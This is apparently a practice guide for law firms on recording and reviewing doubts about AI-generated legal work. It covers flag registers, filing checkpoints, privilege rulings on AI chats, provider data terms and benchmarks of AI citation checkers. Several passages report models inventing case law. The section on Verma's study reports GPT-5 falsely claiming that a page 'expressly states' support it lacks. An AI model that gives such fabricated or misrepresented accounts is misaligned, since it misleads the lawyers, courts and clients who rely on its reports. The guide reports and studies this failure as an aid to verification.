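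Search engines also belong on a firm's list of AI tools. Rasheed said that his staff had no means of using AI, and the judges replied that anyone with access to Google has access to AI. Tahir Mohammed, an immigration adviser whose case the Upper Tribunal heard alongside Rasheed's, at first firmly denied that anyone had used a language model to draft an appeal that cited a nonexistent case. His browsing history did not explain where the case came from. By the hearing, his best guess was that he had unknowingly clicked on "AI Mode" in a Google search.

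The inventory should also show which files each tool can open. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Rob Robinson, 2026) describes a December 2026 ruling against Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case brought by Airbnb. A protective order, which limits what the parties may do with each other's confidential documents, required him to certify an AI tool's safeguards in writing before submitting Airbnb's files to it. Tillman gave a Codex workspace linked to his ChatGPT account access to those files without certifying anything. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, but the magistrate judge held that he had broken the order. A law firm could make the same mistake by letting an AI assistant search a shared drive that contains another party's documents.

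The firm should save a dated copy of each tool's contract terms. Providers change them, and the firm may later have to prove which terms applied on the day someone used the tool.

### Raising and recording a flag

People are more likely to report a doubt if doing so takes only a minute and they know where to send it. One email address or short form is enough. The person raising the flag should give the passage, the document it is in and the reason for the doubt, but should not have to prove that the passage is wrong or that it came from AI. Complaints from clients and opponents and alerts from citation-checking software should go to the same place. Two people need to monitor the channel so that someone still reads the flags when one of them is on holiday. A junior who doubts a partner's work needs a second route, such as the general counsel.

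Whoever receives the flag opens an entry in the flag register, and the reviewer completes it. The register needs ten fields.

| Field | What to enter | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The exact passage, copied before anyone edits it | What did someone doubt, if later drafts changed the wording? |
| Tool and version | Product, model if shown, type of account and date of use | Which other work may contain similar errors, and which contract terms applied? |
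| Prompt | The full request, with a list of any files attached | Did the user ask for support for a conclusion, and did client information go in? |
| Sources used | The documents or search results behind the output, or "none shown" | Did the tool misstate a real source or write without one? |
| Who raised the flag | Name, role, date and time | When did the firm first have notice of the problem? |
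| Location of the output | Every draft, email, template or filing that contains it | Who may have relied on it, and what might need correcting? |
| Reviewer | Name and relevant experience | Was this person independent of the drafter and able to judge the point? |
| Evidence consulted | Databases searched, search terms, and a copy of the source with the passage marked | Could another lawyer repeat the check? |
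| Decision | Correct, corrected or removed, with reasons if anyone disagreed | Did the firm have a reasonable basis for its answer? |
| Time closed | Date, time and the person who lifted the hold | Did the document go out before the review ended? |

Suppose the associate who looks for the opponent's missing case finds it under a different volume number. She enters "corrected" in the decision field and records the judgment and the searches that located it in the evidence field. To complete the location field, she searches the firm's files for the wrong citation and finds it in a letter sent to the client two weeks earlier. Without that field, she might have corrected only the brief.

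A drafter who removes a bad citation before showing the draft to anyone does not need to enter it in the register. If the firm required ten fields for every such correction, its lawyers would probably stop using the register. Some fields may also stay blank. Mohammed could not have named his tool or prompt, and "unknown" is better than a guess that the firm later has to withdraw.

### The hold and the checkpoint

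An email telling colleagues not to use a passage is a weak hold, because the person who files the document may never see the email. In most document systems, an administrator can make the current version read-only and add "HOLD" to its title. The supervising lawyer should also tell the person who will file or send the document about the hold. Drafting can continue in a new copy without the doubtful passage. The reviewer also needs to look for the passage elsewhere, since locking the brief does not lock an email attachment or a template containing the same paragraph.

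This hold differs from a "litigation hold", the usual American term for an instruction to preserve evidence. A firm may need both for the same document.

The checkpoint catches whatever the hold misses, and the Upper Tribunal has supplied a useful model for it. Its amended claim form for judicial review requires a legal representative to sign a statement that every cited authority exists, can be found using the citation provided, and supports the proposition it is cited for. A representative who signs this statement when the authorities are false should ordinarily expect a referral to the regulator. New York adopted a rule with a similar purpose from June 2026. According to Mondaq's *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, lawyers must confirm that their submissions contain no fabricated citations and certify that they have complied. The tribunal's wording makes the better checklist because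 it also expressly covers misrepresented authorities.

At the checkpoint, the person about to file the document looks it up in the register and stops if a flag is open. The signing lawyer then answers the tribunal's three questions for the final version, and the firm saves that version with the answers. If anyone then changes a citation, the document goes back to the signer. Rasheed, by contrast, told the judges that a colleague had completed the claim form and signed it in his name, but he could not say which colleague.

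Letters and written advice also need a checkpoint, though it can be shorter. The sender confirms that no flag is open and that someone has checked every statement of law or fact the recipient is likely to act on.

### The smallest workable version

A sole practitioner can run the system with one spreadsheet and two folders. The first sheet lists her AI tools and links to a saved copy of each contract. The second sheet is the register, with the ten fields as columns. She emails any doubt to herself under a fixed subject line, so she has a dated record even when she is in court and cannot open the spreadsheet. She moves any document with an open flag into a folder called "On hold" and files nothing from it. The other folder contains the authorities she has checked, with the relevant paragraphs marked. Her checkpoint is a half-page list that she completes and saves with each filing.

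A spreadsheet is easy to alter, so a judge may wonder whether the lawyer wrote an entry only after the complaint arrived. The lawyer can reduce that doubt by saving the entry as a PDF and emailing it to herself each time she closes a flag. She should also mark old rows as closed instead of deleting them.

### Whether an opponent can obtain the records

An opponent, a dissatisfied client or a regulator would want to see a firm's register of doubts about its own work. American law offers two main protections against disclosure. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared in anticipation of litigation, and protects a lawyer's own thinking most strongly. On 10 February 2026, two federal courts applied these protections to exchanges with AI systems and reached opposite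 results.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, and Heppner claimed that both protections applied to them.

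Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both claims. He held that the exchanges were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer. He also held that they were not confidential, since the privacy policy for Heppner's version allowed Anthropic to collect his inputs, train on them and disclose them to others, including government regulators. Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, but ruled against him on that too. The work-product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had not prepared the documents or asked for them, and the documents did not reveal the lawyers' strategy. Rakoff added that if a lawyer had directed the work, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like the lawyer's agent, and privilege can cover an agent's communications.

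In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), an employment case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the defendants demanded everything about Sohyon Warner's use of AI in the lawsuit. Warner was representing herself, and the defendants argued that she had given up any protection by using ChatGPT. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the request. He held that a person without a lawyer can claim work-product protection, and loses it only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. He wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons". The defendants had also asked too late, so Patti would have denied most of their motion even without his reasoning about AI.

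Both judges relied on the fact that a chatbot is not a person. Rakoff reasoned that no lawyer had taken part in the conversation, and Patti that Warner had not shown her notes to an opponent. The National Law Review's *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* points out that these positions are compatible, because privilege depends on confidentiality and work product has a narrower test for waiver. But the judges disagreed about who can create work product. Rakoff limited the protection to material prepared by lawyers or at their request, and declined to follow an earlier New York decision that extended it further. Patti applied a civil rule that expressly covers material prepared by a party.

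Several civil courts have since sided with Patti. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the US District Court for the District of Colorado held that the doctrine could protect a self-represented man's AI materials, though he had to name the tool he had used with the other side's confidential information. In *Tate*, a Texas business judge expressly rejected the *Heppner* reasoning. He protected most of a company principal's ChatGPT conversations but made the company disclose which of the other side's documents it had shared with the tool. A firm can make disclosures like these from the tool and prompt fields of its register.

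None of these rulings concerned a law firm's own use of AI, and lawyers are probably in a stronger position. Mondaq's *The Emerging Framework On AI Prompts, Privilege, And Discovery* describes two federal decisions in California, *Tremblay* and *Concord*, that treated lawyers' litigation prompts as opinion work product, which has nearly absolute protection. A lawyer who uses AI to draft a lease isn't anticipating litigation, so work product is unlikely to help. Any protection would have to come from privilege, and the confidentiality of the tool would matter much more.

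### What may protect the firm's review notes

Part of the *Warner* order that doesn't concern AI is also useful on internal reviews. Warner had asked for two reports that Gilbarco's compliance staff wrote after internal investigations. Patti read both privately. He held that the investigators had prepared them in anticipation of litigation "as opposed to the ordinary course of business", and that privilege and work product both covered them. Gilbarco had given Warner the names of the people interviewed, so she could have questioned them about the facts herself.

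A firm that records every flag under a standing procedure does so in the ordinary course of business, which weakens a claim that its whole register is work product. Individual entries may be better protected. Notes a lawyer makes while checking a case for a brief in a pending lawsuit should normally count as work product against the opponent, because the lawyer is preparing for that lawsuit. Notes on a flagged paragraph in routine contract advice have no such basis for protection. In England and Wales, litigation privilege requires litigation to be the document's dominant purpose, and notes made mainly to satisfy an office procedure may fail that test.

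The firm should keep two kinds of record. The first is a register of what someone doubted, what the reviewer searched, what the source says and what the firm decided. The second is a separate legal analysis for any flag that suggests the firm may be liable or have to report itself. The firm's general counsel or an outside lawyer should direct that inquiry and write the analysis. Marking the register "privileged" would not give it the same protection, because courts look at why people made a document and who received it.

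Even protected notes may have to be disclosed. If the firm uses its notes after an error to prove that it made a reasonable inquiry, it usually cannot rely on the helpful pages and withhold the rest. A client who sues the firm may also have a right to much of the file. Reviewers should therefore write every entry assuming that a judge could read it. "Searched two databases by name and citation; no result" would help the firm, but speculation about a colleague's carelessness would not.

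### Confidentiality and the provider's own monitoring

The register contains prompts, which often include client information. The SRA's warning notice cites UKUT 81's remark about ChatGPT and the public domain. In the judges' view, lawyers who upload confidential documents to "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" breach confidentiality and waive privilege. They said this might justify referral to a regulator and should in any event be referred to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Mohammed had disclosed at his hearing that he used ChatGPT to improve emails to clients and summarise government decision letters. The judges said that closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot could do such work without these risks.

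"Open-source" normally describes software whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. The Law Gazette takes the tribunal's phrase to mean public or consumer tools, and notes that the remark was an observation in a professional conduct case, not a binding ruling in a dispute about privilege. Text typed into a private ChatGPT conversation goes to the provider's computers, where the provider may store and use it, but it does not appear on a public web page, so the claim that uploads enter the public domain also goes too far. Braswell reasoned in *Morgan* that sending information through another company's system does not forfeit all privacy. English firms should still follow the tribunal's warning, because the SRA has repeated it.

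A firm's inventory of AI tools should record the exact account and contract for each one, because a name like "ChatGPT" or "Copilot" does not show how the provider treats the data. Goodwin (2026) notes that many providers sell public and business versions of the same tool, with very different terms on training, retention and access.

Business terms may still allow abuse monitoring. Many providers use software to scan prompts and outputs for prohibited uses, such as fraud, hacking or help with weapons. If the software marks a conversation as suspicious, the provider may keep a copy for longer than usual and send it to an employee or contractor for review. Because the software relies mainly on the text, it may mark a conversation as suspicious when a defence lawyer pastes in a client's messages about a drug sale to prepare for trial, or when a fraud specialist quotes from an indictment. The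 reviewer may then read confidential material without the lawyer finding out.

A ban on training does not prevent this, and neither does a promise not to disclose data to third parties, because the provider's employees are not third parties to the provider. Before approving a tool for client information, the firm should find these terms in its current contract:

- Training: whether the provider may use prompts, outputs or user feedback to train its models.
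- Retention: how long it keeps ordinary conversations, and whether it keeps flagged ones for longer.
- Human review: who may read a conversation, what triggers a review, and whether the firm can opt out or will receive notice.
- Disclosure: which contractors receive the data, and whether they have accepted the same restrictions.
- Deletion: whether the firm can have its data deleted on request, including copies in monitoring systems.

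Some providers offer zero data retention, meaning they do not store prompts and outputs after answering. This can greatly reduce the chance that a provider's employee reads them later, but the exceptions differ between providers, and flagged content is the first one to check for. No contract can rule out legally required disclosure. Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) adds that limits on training, retention and human review support a claim of confidentiality but do not create privilege by themselves.

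A protective order may demand more than the firm's usual terms. According to Mondaq's account of *Morgan*, a party may put confidential material only into a tool whose provider has agreed not to train on it or disclose it to third parties, except contractors that the service needs and that accept equivalent duties. The provider must also delete the data on request, and the party must keep written documentation of these promises. The account mentions no ban on review by the provider's staff, although the plaintiff had proposed one, so a firm that wants one must negotiate it separately. The order in *Jeffries*, a Kansas federal case decided five days earlier, barred the use of consumer AI tools on any material obtained from the other side, confidential or not.

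### How long to keep the records

Keeping chat records for only a short time limits the damage from a data breach and leaves less for an opponent to request. It also suits UK data protection law, which bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. But someone may question a document long after its author closed the chat. Goldberg Segalla filed the *Jordan* motion 64 days before its opponents reported the invented case. City Law Practice lodged its claim 55 days before a judge listed the errors. Potomac Law warns that consumer tools may delete temporary chats after 30 days. In either case, that would have removed the prompts before anyone raised a flag.

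Firms need to take particular care to record the prompts their experts use. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a case in which an expert's team used AI prompts to select the documents she reviewed. The rules require a party to disclose the basis for an expert's opinions, and a federal judge held that the prompts were part of that basis, but nobody had kept a complete record of them.

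Deletion can also look like concealment. Potomac Law describes *Fortis v. Krafton*, in which the chief executive of a video game company asked ChatGPT how to avoid a large payment connected with a studio the company had bought, and later deleted his queries. The company said he deleted them before it could reasonably have expected a lawsuit. The Delaware court still had the answers he had pasted into Slack, and used them to find that the company's stated reasons for dismissing the studio's leaders were a pretext. The deletion removed his questions, which might have put some of those answers in context, and gave his opponents another reason to doubt his motives.

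In a December 2026 memorandum, the US Attorney General told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records can reliably show what its AI systems and their users did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Rob Robinson, 2026) reports that the memorandum singles out zero data retention as a practice companies may have to justify. The guidance creates no new legal duty and prescribes no method of record-keeping. A law firm can reasonably cite client confidentiality to justify zero retention, provided it keeps its own copy of what matters.

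The best compromise is probably for the firm to keep records for a long time and the provider to keep them only briefly. When a document leaves the firm, the drafter saves the prompts and outputs behind any AI-assisted passage to the client's file. The firm keeps these, along with register entries and the reviewer's evidence, for as long as the rest of the file. Abandoned experiments and routine formatting requests can be deleted after a short fixed period. The firm should write these periods down and have its systems apply them automatically, so that it can give a court one consistent account of what it deletes and when.

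A firm has to stop automatic deletion of records about a matter once it should expect litigation about that matter. *From Signal to ChatGPT* (Stuhlmiller and Guarnera, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which executives connected with the sale of World Wrestling Entertainment set their messages to disappear within hours or days, despite instructions to preserve them. The judge presumed certain facts against them, which they could rebut only with clear and convincing evidence. The court held that the duty to preserve messages about the sale began before the company's lawyers sent a notice about it, and that each person had to switch off deletion on their own account. A flag reporting a fabricated authority in a filed brief should be enough warning for a firm to stop deletion at once, because a motion for sanctions may follow.

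## How outputs come to be flagged

Doubts about an AI output can come from the person who used the tool, a colleague, a monitor (software that checks outputs automatically), the client, the opponent or the court. Each encounters the work at a different stage and with different information, so each tends to miss errors that another would catch.

### Flags from inside the firm

The user sees the output first and knows what they asked for, so they can notice when an answer ignores half the question or agrees suspiciously well with a prompt that asked for support. But they usually have to open the source to discover that an answer misrepresents an authority. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of American public defenders' views on AI, quotes one defender on the AI tools in Westlaw and Lexis, the two main subscription databases. Such a tool, asked whether Missouri recognises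 temporary insanity, might describe a split among the courts and cite a case, but the defender found that "when you read the case", it did not support the answer.

Some users never check the output. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how AI models respond when legal authority is missing, mentions an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

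Users may also check a tool's output less carefully after it has been right many times. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that a language model can produce a run of correct legal analysis and then start inventing authority. A lawyer who spot-checks the opening paragraphs might therefore become less careful just before the errors begin. The argument rests on a mathematical model with a single attention head, the component that weighs earlier words when choosing the next one. Real systems have many heads, and the study did not include lawyers, so it cannot show how often this happens. The possibility is still a good reason to check later citations as carefully as earlier ones.

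A user can also miss errors by checking too early. Quinn Patton, a Maryland firm, researched cases in Westlaw and then used a closed AI system to edit its briefs. According to The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026), the lawyers said the system introduced errors during the editing, and a federal judge complained of "rampant citation issues", including inaccurate quotations. Even if the lawyers had compared every quotation with Westlaw before the editing, they could still have filed the errors, so users need to compare quotations again after the last AI edit.

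A colleague has less invested in the draft, and one who knows the field may notice that a leading case is missing or that a holding sounds wrong. But she usually sees only the finished prose, not the prompt, and may assume that the drafter read the cases, as Mason did in *Jordan*. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, examined 114 US cases in which an opponent or the court had identified suspected AI errors in a lawyer's filing, and found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or small firms. Sole practitioners have no colleague to flag errors, which may explain part of that figure, but most American law firms are small anyway.

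A monitor can run the same test on every citation in a brief, whoever wrote it. It is much less useful for errors of judgment, such as a needless concession or a dropped argument. AI providers' monitoring of prompts is no substitute, because it does not check for legal mistakes.

### Flags from outside the firm

The client usually knows the facts better than anyone at the firm. She can see that a letter puts a meeting in the wrong month, or that a draft concedes a point she wanted to fight. Unless she is a lawyer, she probably can't tell whether a case supports the argument. She may also paste the firm's advice into a chatbot and send back its objections, which may be wrong.

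Opposing lawyers have the strongest motive to find errors, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* notes that they often point out invented cases. They did so with Sullivan & Cromwell's bankruptcy filing. But they normally see a document only after the firm has filed or sent it, and they have little reason to report a mistake that helps their own side.

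Opposing lawyers also miss obvious errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025, a lawyer used ChatGPT to improve his briefs. WisBlawg (2025), the University of Wisconsin law library's blog, reports that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The opposing lawyers apparently learned of this only when the court ordered him to explain himself. The court fined him $10,000 but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers had not alerted the court. According to the ABA Journal, April Dawson, a law professor in North Carolina, has tracked later decisions in which judges used increasingly strong language about opponents who fail to notice such errors.

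UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* reports that New York appeal judges preparing for a hearing also noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases in a brief and ten others that misrepresented the law. Judge Hector LaSalle asked the opposing lawyer why he had not raised them. A firm therefore should not treat an opponent's silence as evidence that its own brief is sound, and it should run the same checks on the briefs it receives.

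Judges and their clerks have the training and databases to find almost any false authority, but they have little time and can make the same mistakes. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as apparent users of AI in *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California case in which the appeal court reversed the judgment in May 2026. The entry records one fabricated case and one misrepresented rule of law. By the time a judge flags an error, the firm has also lost its chance to correct it before anyone relied on it.

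### How an automated citation checker works

A citation checker performs up to four steps, and some products stop after the second.

Automated citation checking begins by extracting the citations from the text. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, a service that other programs can connect to, does this with Eyecite, software whose developers analysed more than 50 million American citations to learn the formats. The service does not check citations that Eyecite fails to recognise, so the user should compare the number of citations it found with the number in the brief.

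The checker then looks up each citation. The Free Law Project service compares it with about 18 million citations in CourtListener, the non-profit's free database of American court decisions. The service matches valid citations to opinions and identifies invalid or ambiguous ones (Free Law Project, 2024). A careful checker also compares the case names. For example, 995 F.2d 348 is a real citation, but it belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*, so a brief that uses it for another case contains an error.

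A failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is invented. In a hands-on test, LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) found that a checker of this type caught made-up citations but also marked several genuine ones as invalid. Some had only a Westlaw number, which CourtListener could not match, and others used abbreviated party names. Users can also miss invented citations. Hicks explains that CourtListener's public lookup page checks only the first citation in a pasted passage. A user who pastes in a whole paragraph could therefore take one valid result as approval of all of it.

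In the third step, the checker searches the opinion for the quoted words. It has to allow for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers properly use to shorten a quotation, without accepting a changed word. Even an exact match does not show whether the words came from the court's decision or a dissent.

Finally, the checker gives a language model the sentence from the brief and the cited page or opinion, and asks whether the source supports the sentence. This step is needed because the earlier ones can't detect a real case cited for a point it does not decide. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes Mellea-LRC, a free, open-source checker that tests whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The team tried it on 26 court filings containing false citations, and it took about eight minutes per document. The announcement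 gives no error rates, which a firm would need before relying on the tool.

None of these steps shows whether a later court overturned the case. For that, a lawyer needs a citator, a database that tracks how later decisions have treated earlier ones.

### Comparing an answer with its sources

In *HalluGraph*, Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025) propose a different check for tools that retrieve documents before they write. Their software turns the retrieved documents, the user's question and the answer into knowledge graphs. These are networks of entities, such as people, companies, dates and legal provisions, linked by relations such as "must pay" or "held that".

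HalluGraph then calculates two scores between 0 and 1. Entity grounding is the share of entities in the answer that also appear in the documents or the question. Relation preservation is the share of the answer's relations that the documents or the question support. A combined score typically weights entity grounding at about 0.7 and relation preservation at about 0.3.

Suppose a lease requires the landlord to return a deposit of $2,000 to the tenant by 1 March, but the AI answer says the tenant must return it to the landlord. The landlord, the tenant, the sum and the date all appear in the lease, so entity grounding is 1. If the lease supports one of the answer's two relations, relation preservation is 0.5. The combined score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, which looks high despite the error. A firm using such a tool should look at the two scores separately.

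The researchers tested HalluGraph on 1,100 question-and-answer pairs based on 25 leases and 25 appeal court opinions. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sound answer scores better than a randomly chosen faulty one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. HalluGraph reached 0.94 on the leases and 0.84 on the opinions. BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, reached only 0.60 and 0.54, because swapping one company's name for another barely changes a sentence's score.

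These results probably overstate HalluGraph's performance. The researchers, who work at the consultancy Devoteam, created many of the errors by swapping names, the kind of error that entity grounding detects. Relation preservation alone scored only 0.65. The method also performed worse than chance on a benchmark of short texts, which contain too few entities to compare. Because it compares an answer only with the question and the retrieved documents, it would not flag an accurate summary of a case that a later court had overturned. Its main advantage for a reviewer is that each flag identifies the missing entity or unsupported relation.

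### The "Who Checks the Citations?" benchmark

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested how well AI systems find errors that other people have put into legal briefs. They sorted the errors they had seen in real court filings into five types:

- a non-existent citation;
- a mismatched name, where the case name and the citation number belong to different cases;
- an incorrect page reference within the right case;
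- a misquotation, where the exact words do not appear in the case;
- a misrepresentation of a real case.

The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 statements that language models had written about what real cases decided, and checked each against Westlaw. Only 42 were correct. The 1,300 excerpts contained 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them false.

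They ran the systems on 390 of the excerpts. Five models worked as agents, meaning they could take up to 30 steps to choose their own searches, open opinions and keep notes on what they had verified. The sixth system was Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, running the model Opus 4.8 with access to CourtListener and the web.

The researchers scored each system on precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's flags that were real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that it flagged. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. If 5% of citations are false, a system that flags every citation has perfect recall but an F1 below 10%.

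| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall: non-existent citations | Recall: misrepresentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% | 93.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% | 100% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 100% | 48.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.1% | 55.1% | 30.5% | 83.9% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% | 100% | 60.3% |
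| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 41.1% | 18.6% | 58.1% | 45.8% |

Claude Code had the best F1, 68.8%, but missed more than a third of the errors. GPT-5 missed fewer than one in six, but about three in five of its flags were false alarms. A firm with people to investigate flags might reasonably prefer GPT-5 despite its lower F1. GPT-5 relied heavily on search tools and found only 58.2% of the errors without them.

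Many false alarms came from gaps in the free data. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup did not recognise. Gemini flagged 65.9% of these as false, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code about 11%. The better systems looked for the case elsewhere before deciding. They were also sometimes right when the researchers expected them to be wrong. GPT-5's flags, for example, led the researchers to more than ten typing errors that lawyers had left in the original briefs.

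Most of the systems in Liu and colleagues' study caught incorrect page references less often than misrepresentations, although the paper concludes that misrepresentations are the hardest errors to detect. GPT-5 caught 52.8% of incorrect page references and 83.2% of misrepresentations. Much of the difficulty with page references comes from missing data, because about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or page numbers. Better access to paginated opinions should help more with page references than with misrepresentations, because detecting a misrepresentation also requires legal judgment.

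In one excerpt, the original brief said that parole commissioners could be sued when they acted under a particular District of Columbia statute. The researchers replaced the statute with the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The cited case is real and does concern parole commissioners, so to find the error, a system has to locate the right passage, identify what the court decided and detect that the altered brief gives a different reason.

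In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) found that models checking citations often miss a wrong page number. He replaced either the whole case or only the page number in genuine citations, then asked 14 model configurations whether the source supported the text. They caught 93% to 100% of substitutions from an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

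In Verma's clearest example, he changed a reference from the correct page, which discusses reading statements in context, to one about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the changed reference and supplied a supporting sentence that was not on the page. About two thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed came with similar explanations, which claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it does not. The models seem to treat a shared topic as support. A reviewer who reads only the checker's explanation could be persuaded to drop a valid doubt.

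Both studies used artificial errors, so their figures may not match performance on real filings, and models newer than Opus 4.8 may do better. As checkers improve, they will also have more citations to check. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default models. The share of false citations fell from around 25% to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also wrote more citations per document and cited less familiar cases.

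### Why an unflagged citation still needs checking

The following figures are illustrative. A brief contains 60 citations, 3 of them false. The firm's checker has 70% recall, and it wrongly flags 5% of sound citations. On average, it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 false citations | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 57 sound citations | 2.85 | 54.15 |

The checker correctly flags about two of the three false citations and raises about three false flags. If the reviewer investigates all five flags and decides each correctly, the brief still contains 0.9 false citations on average. If the checker's misses are independent, the chance that it catches all three false citations is 0.7³, or about 34%, which leaves about a 66% chance that at least one remains in the brief.

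If all three citations misrepresent cases in the same way, the checker may tend to catch or miss them together rather than independently. This makes it less likely that at least one goes undetected, but more likely that all three do.

The chance of missing an error also depends on the kind of error. If the check catches 95% of errors, which is realistic for invented cases, the chance that it misses at least one of three falls to 14%. If it catches 50%, which is closer to Verma's results for wrong pages in court opinions, the chance rises to about 88%. The 5% false-alarm rate is also optimistic for subtle errors. Claude Opus 4.6, the most cautious model in Verma's test, wrongly flagged 5.1% of sound citations in court opinions when he told it to verify the exact page, and it caught 51.5% of the wrong pages.

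In the example, a citation's chance of being false falls from 5% before the check to about 1.6% if the checker does not flag it. This helps in deciding which citations to examine first, but an unflagged citation can still be false. The signing lawyer certifies all 60 citations, including the roughly 55 that have no flag.

The example also shows why firms should be careful with suppliers' precision figures. Only about 42% of this checker's flags are correct. If 15 of the 60 citations were false, roughly the proportion in Liu's benchmark, the same checker's precision would be 82%. A supplier that tests its product on documents with many errors will report higher precision than a firm will see if its own documents contain few.

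### Why people raise doubts or keep quiet

Suppose a junior associate receives a partner's brief at four o'clock and is told to file it by six. She opens one of the cases and can't find the proposition it is cited for on the cited page. If she raises the doubt and is wrong, she has delayed the filing and shown the partner that she misread a case. If she says nothing, probably nothing will happen that evening. She can also tell herself that the partner has worked in this field for 20 years and must know what the case says.

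The partner's experience is weaker evidence that a passage is right if AI wrote it, because the partner may never have read the case. An associate who knows AI wrote the passage will find it easier to trust her own reading, so partners should mark the AI passages in their own drafts too.

Fear of blame can also keep people quiet. Restrepo and colleagues mention a Massachusetts case in which a senior lawyer tried to blame "interns" for fictitious citations. A junior who expects this treatment may keep a private note of her doubt instead of raising it. If a firm dismisses everyone who admits to an AI error, the next drafter who finds one in a filed brief may hide it. The firm can reserve its most serious penalties for concealment, as the judges did in *Mata* and *LNU*, and respond to promptly reported mistakes with correction and training.

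Frequent false alarms can discourage people too. About five in six of Gemini 2.5 Flash's flags in Liu's test were wrong, and a lawyer who has cleared a dozen false flags in one brief may stop opening the flagged cases. Clearer messages would help. The checker that LawNext tested gave the same "not found" message for invented cases and for real ones cited only by a Westlaw number. A firm should prefer a tool that distinguishes "not in this database" from "this number belongs to another case", since the second is much stronger evidence of an error.

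For juniors, the most useful change is probably to make raising doubts part of the job. The partner can ask the associate to return every brief with a list of the authorities she could not confirm. She is then doing an assigned task, and an empty list means she has opened every case and found the support. She can word each entry as a question, such as "I can't find this on page 371. Which passage did you have in mind?" If the partner is right, he can point to the passage. The associate also needs time to ask, so the firm should set an internal deadline for the draft, ideally at least a day before filing.

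## Deciding how urgent a flag is and how much checking it needs

The supervising lawyer has to decide how soon someone must deal with a flag and how thoroughly they must check it. Urgent flags often don't need the most checking. A wrong date in a letter that goes out in an hour is urgent, but checking it takes a minute. A doubtful case in a memo for a trial next spring can wait a week, though the reviewer may need half a day to read it and the later decisions that discuss it.

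### What to find out about a flag

A flag's urgency depends mostly on who has received the output. A passage still in draft can mislead only colleagues, and the drafter can delete it. A client who has received it may act on it, and once it is filed, the signing lawyer has certified it to the court. The Law Gazette reports that in *Cork v Smith*, the case about a junior solicitor's letters, AI-assisted material came before the High Court without adequate verification. The firm apologised and reported itself to the SRA.

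A close deadline makes a flag more urgent but does not reduce the checking the document needs. A lawyer who lacks time to check a passage can usually remove it or ask for an extension.

She should also consider whether anyone could undo the harm. A lawyer can telephone a client who has not yet signed a contract, but usually cannot revive a claim after the time limit for bringing it has passed. Withdrawing a court document repairs only part of the damage. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the CoCounsel case, the Sixth Circuit found false quotations in Steven Howe's briefs for a man appealing his prison sentence. The judges removed Howe from the case, locked the briefs and ordered a new lawyer to write replacements, so the client had to wait longer for a decision.

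How thoroughly to check an output depends largely on how much of the result rests on it. A simple test is to delete the flagged sentence and see whether the conclusion still stands. A brief that cites five cases for a familiar rule can usually lose one of them. If only one case supports the exception the client relies on, the reviewer should read the whole case and check how later courts have treated it.

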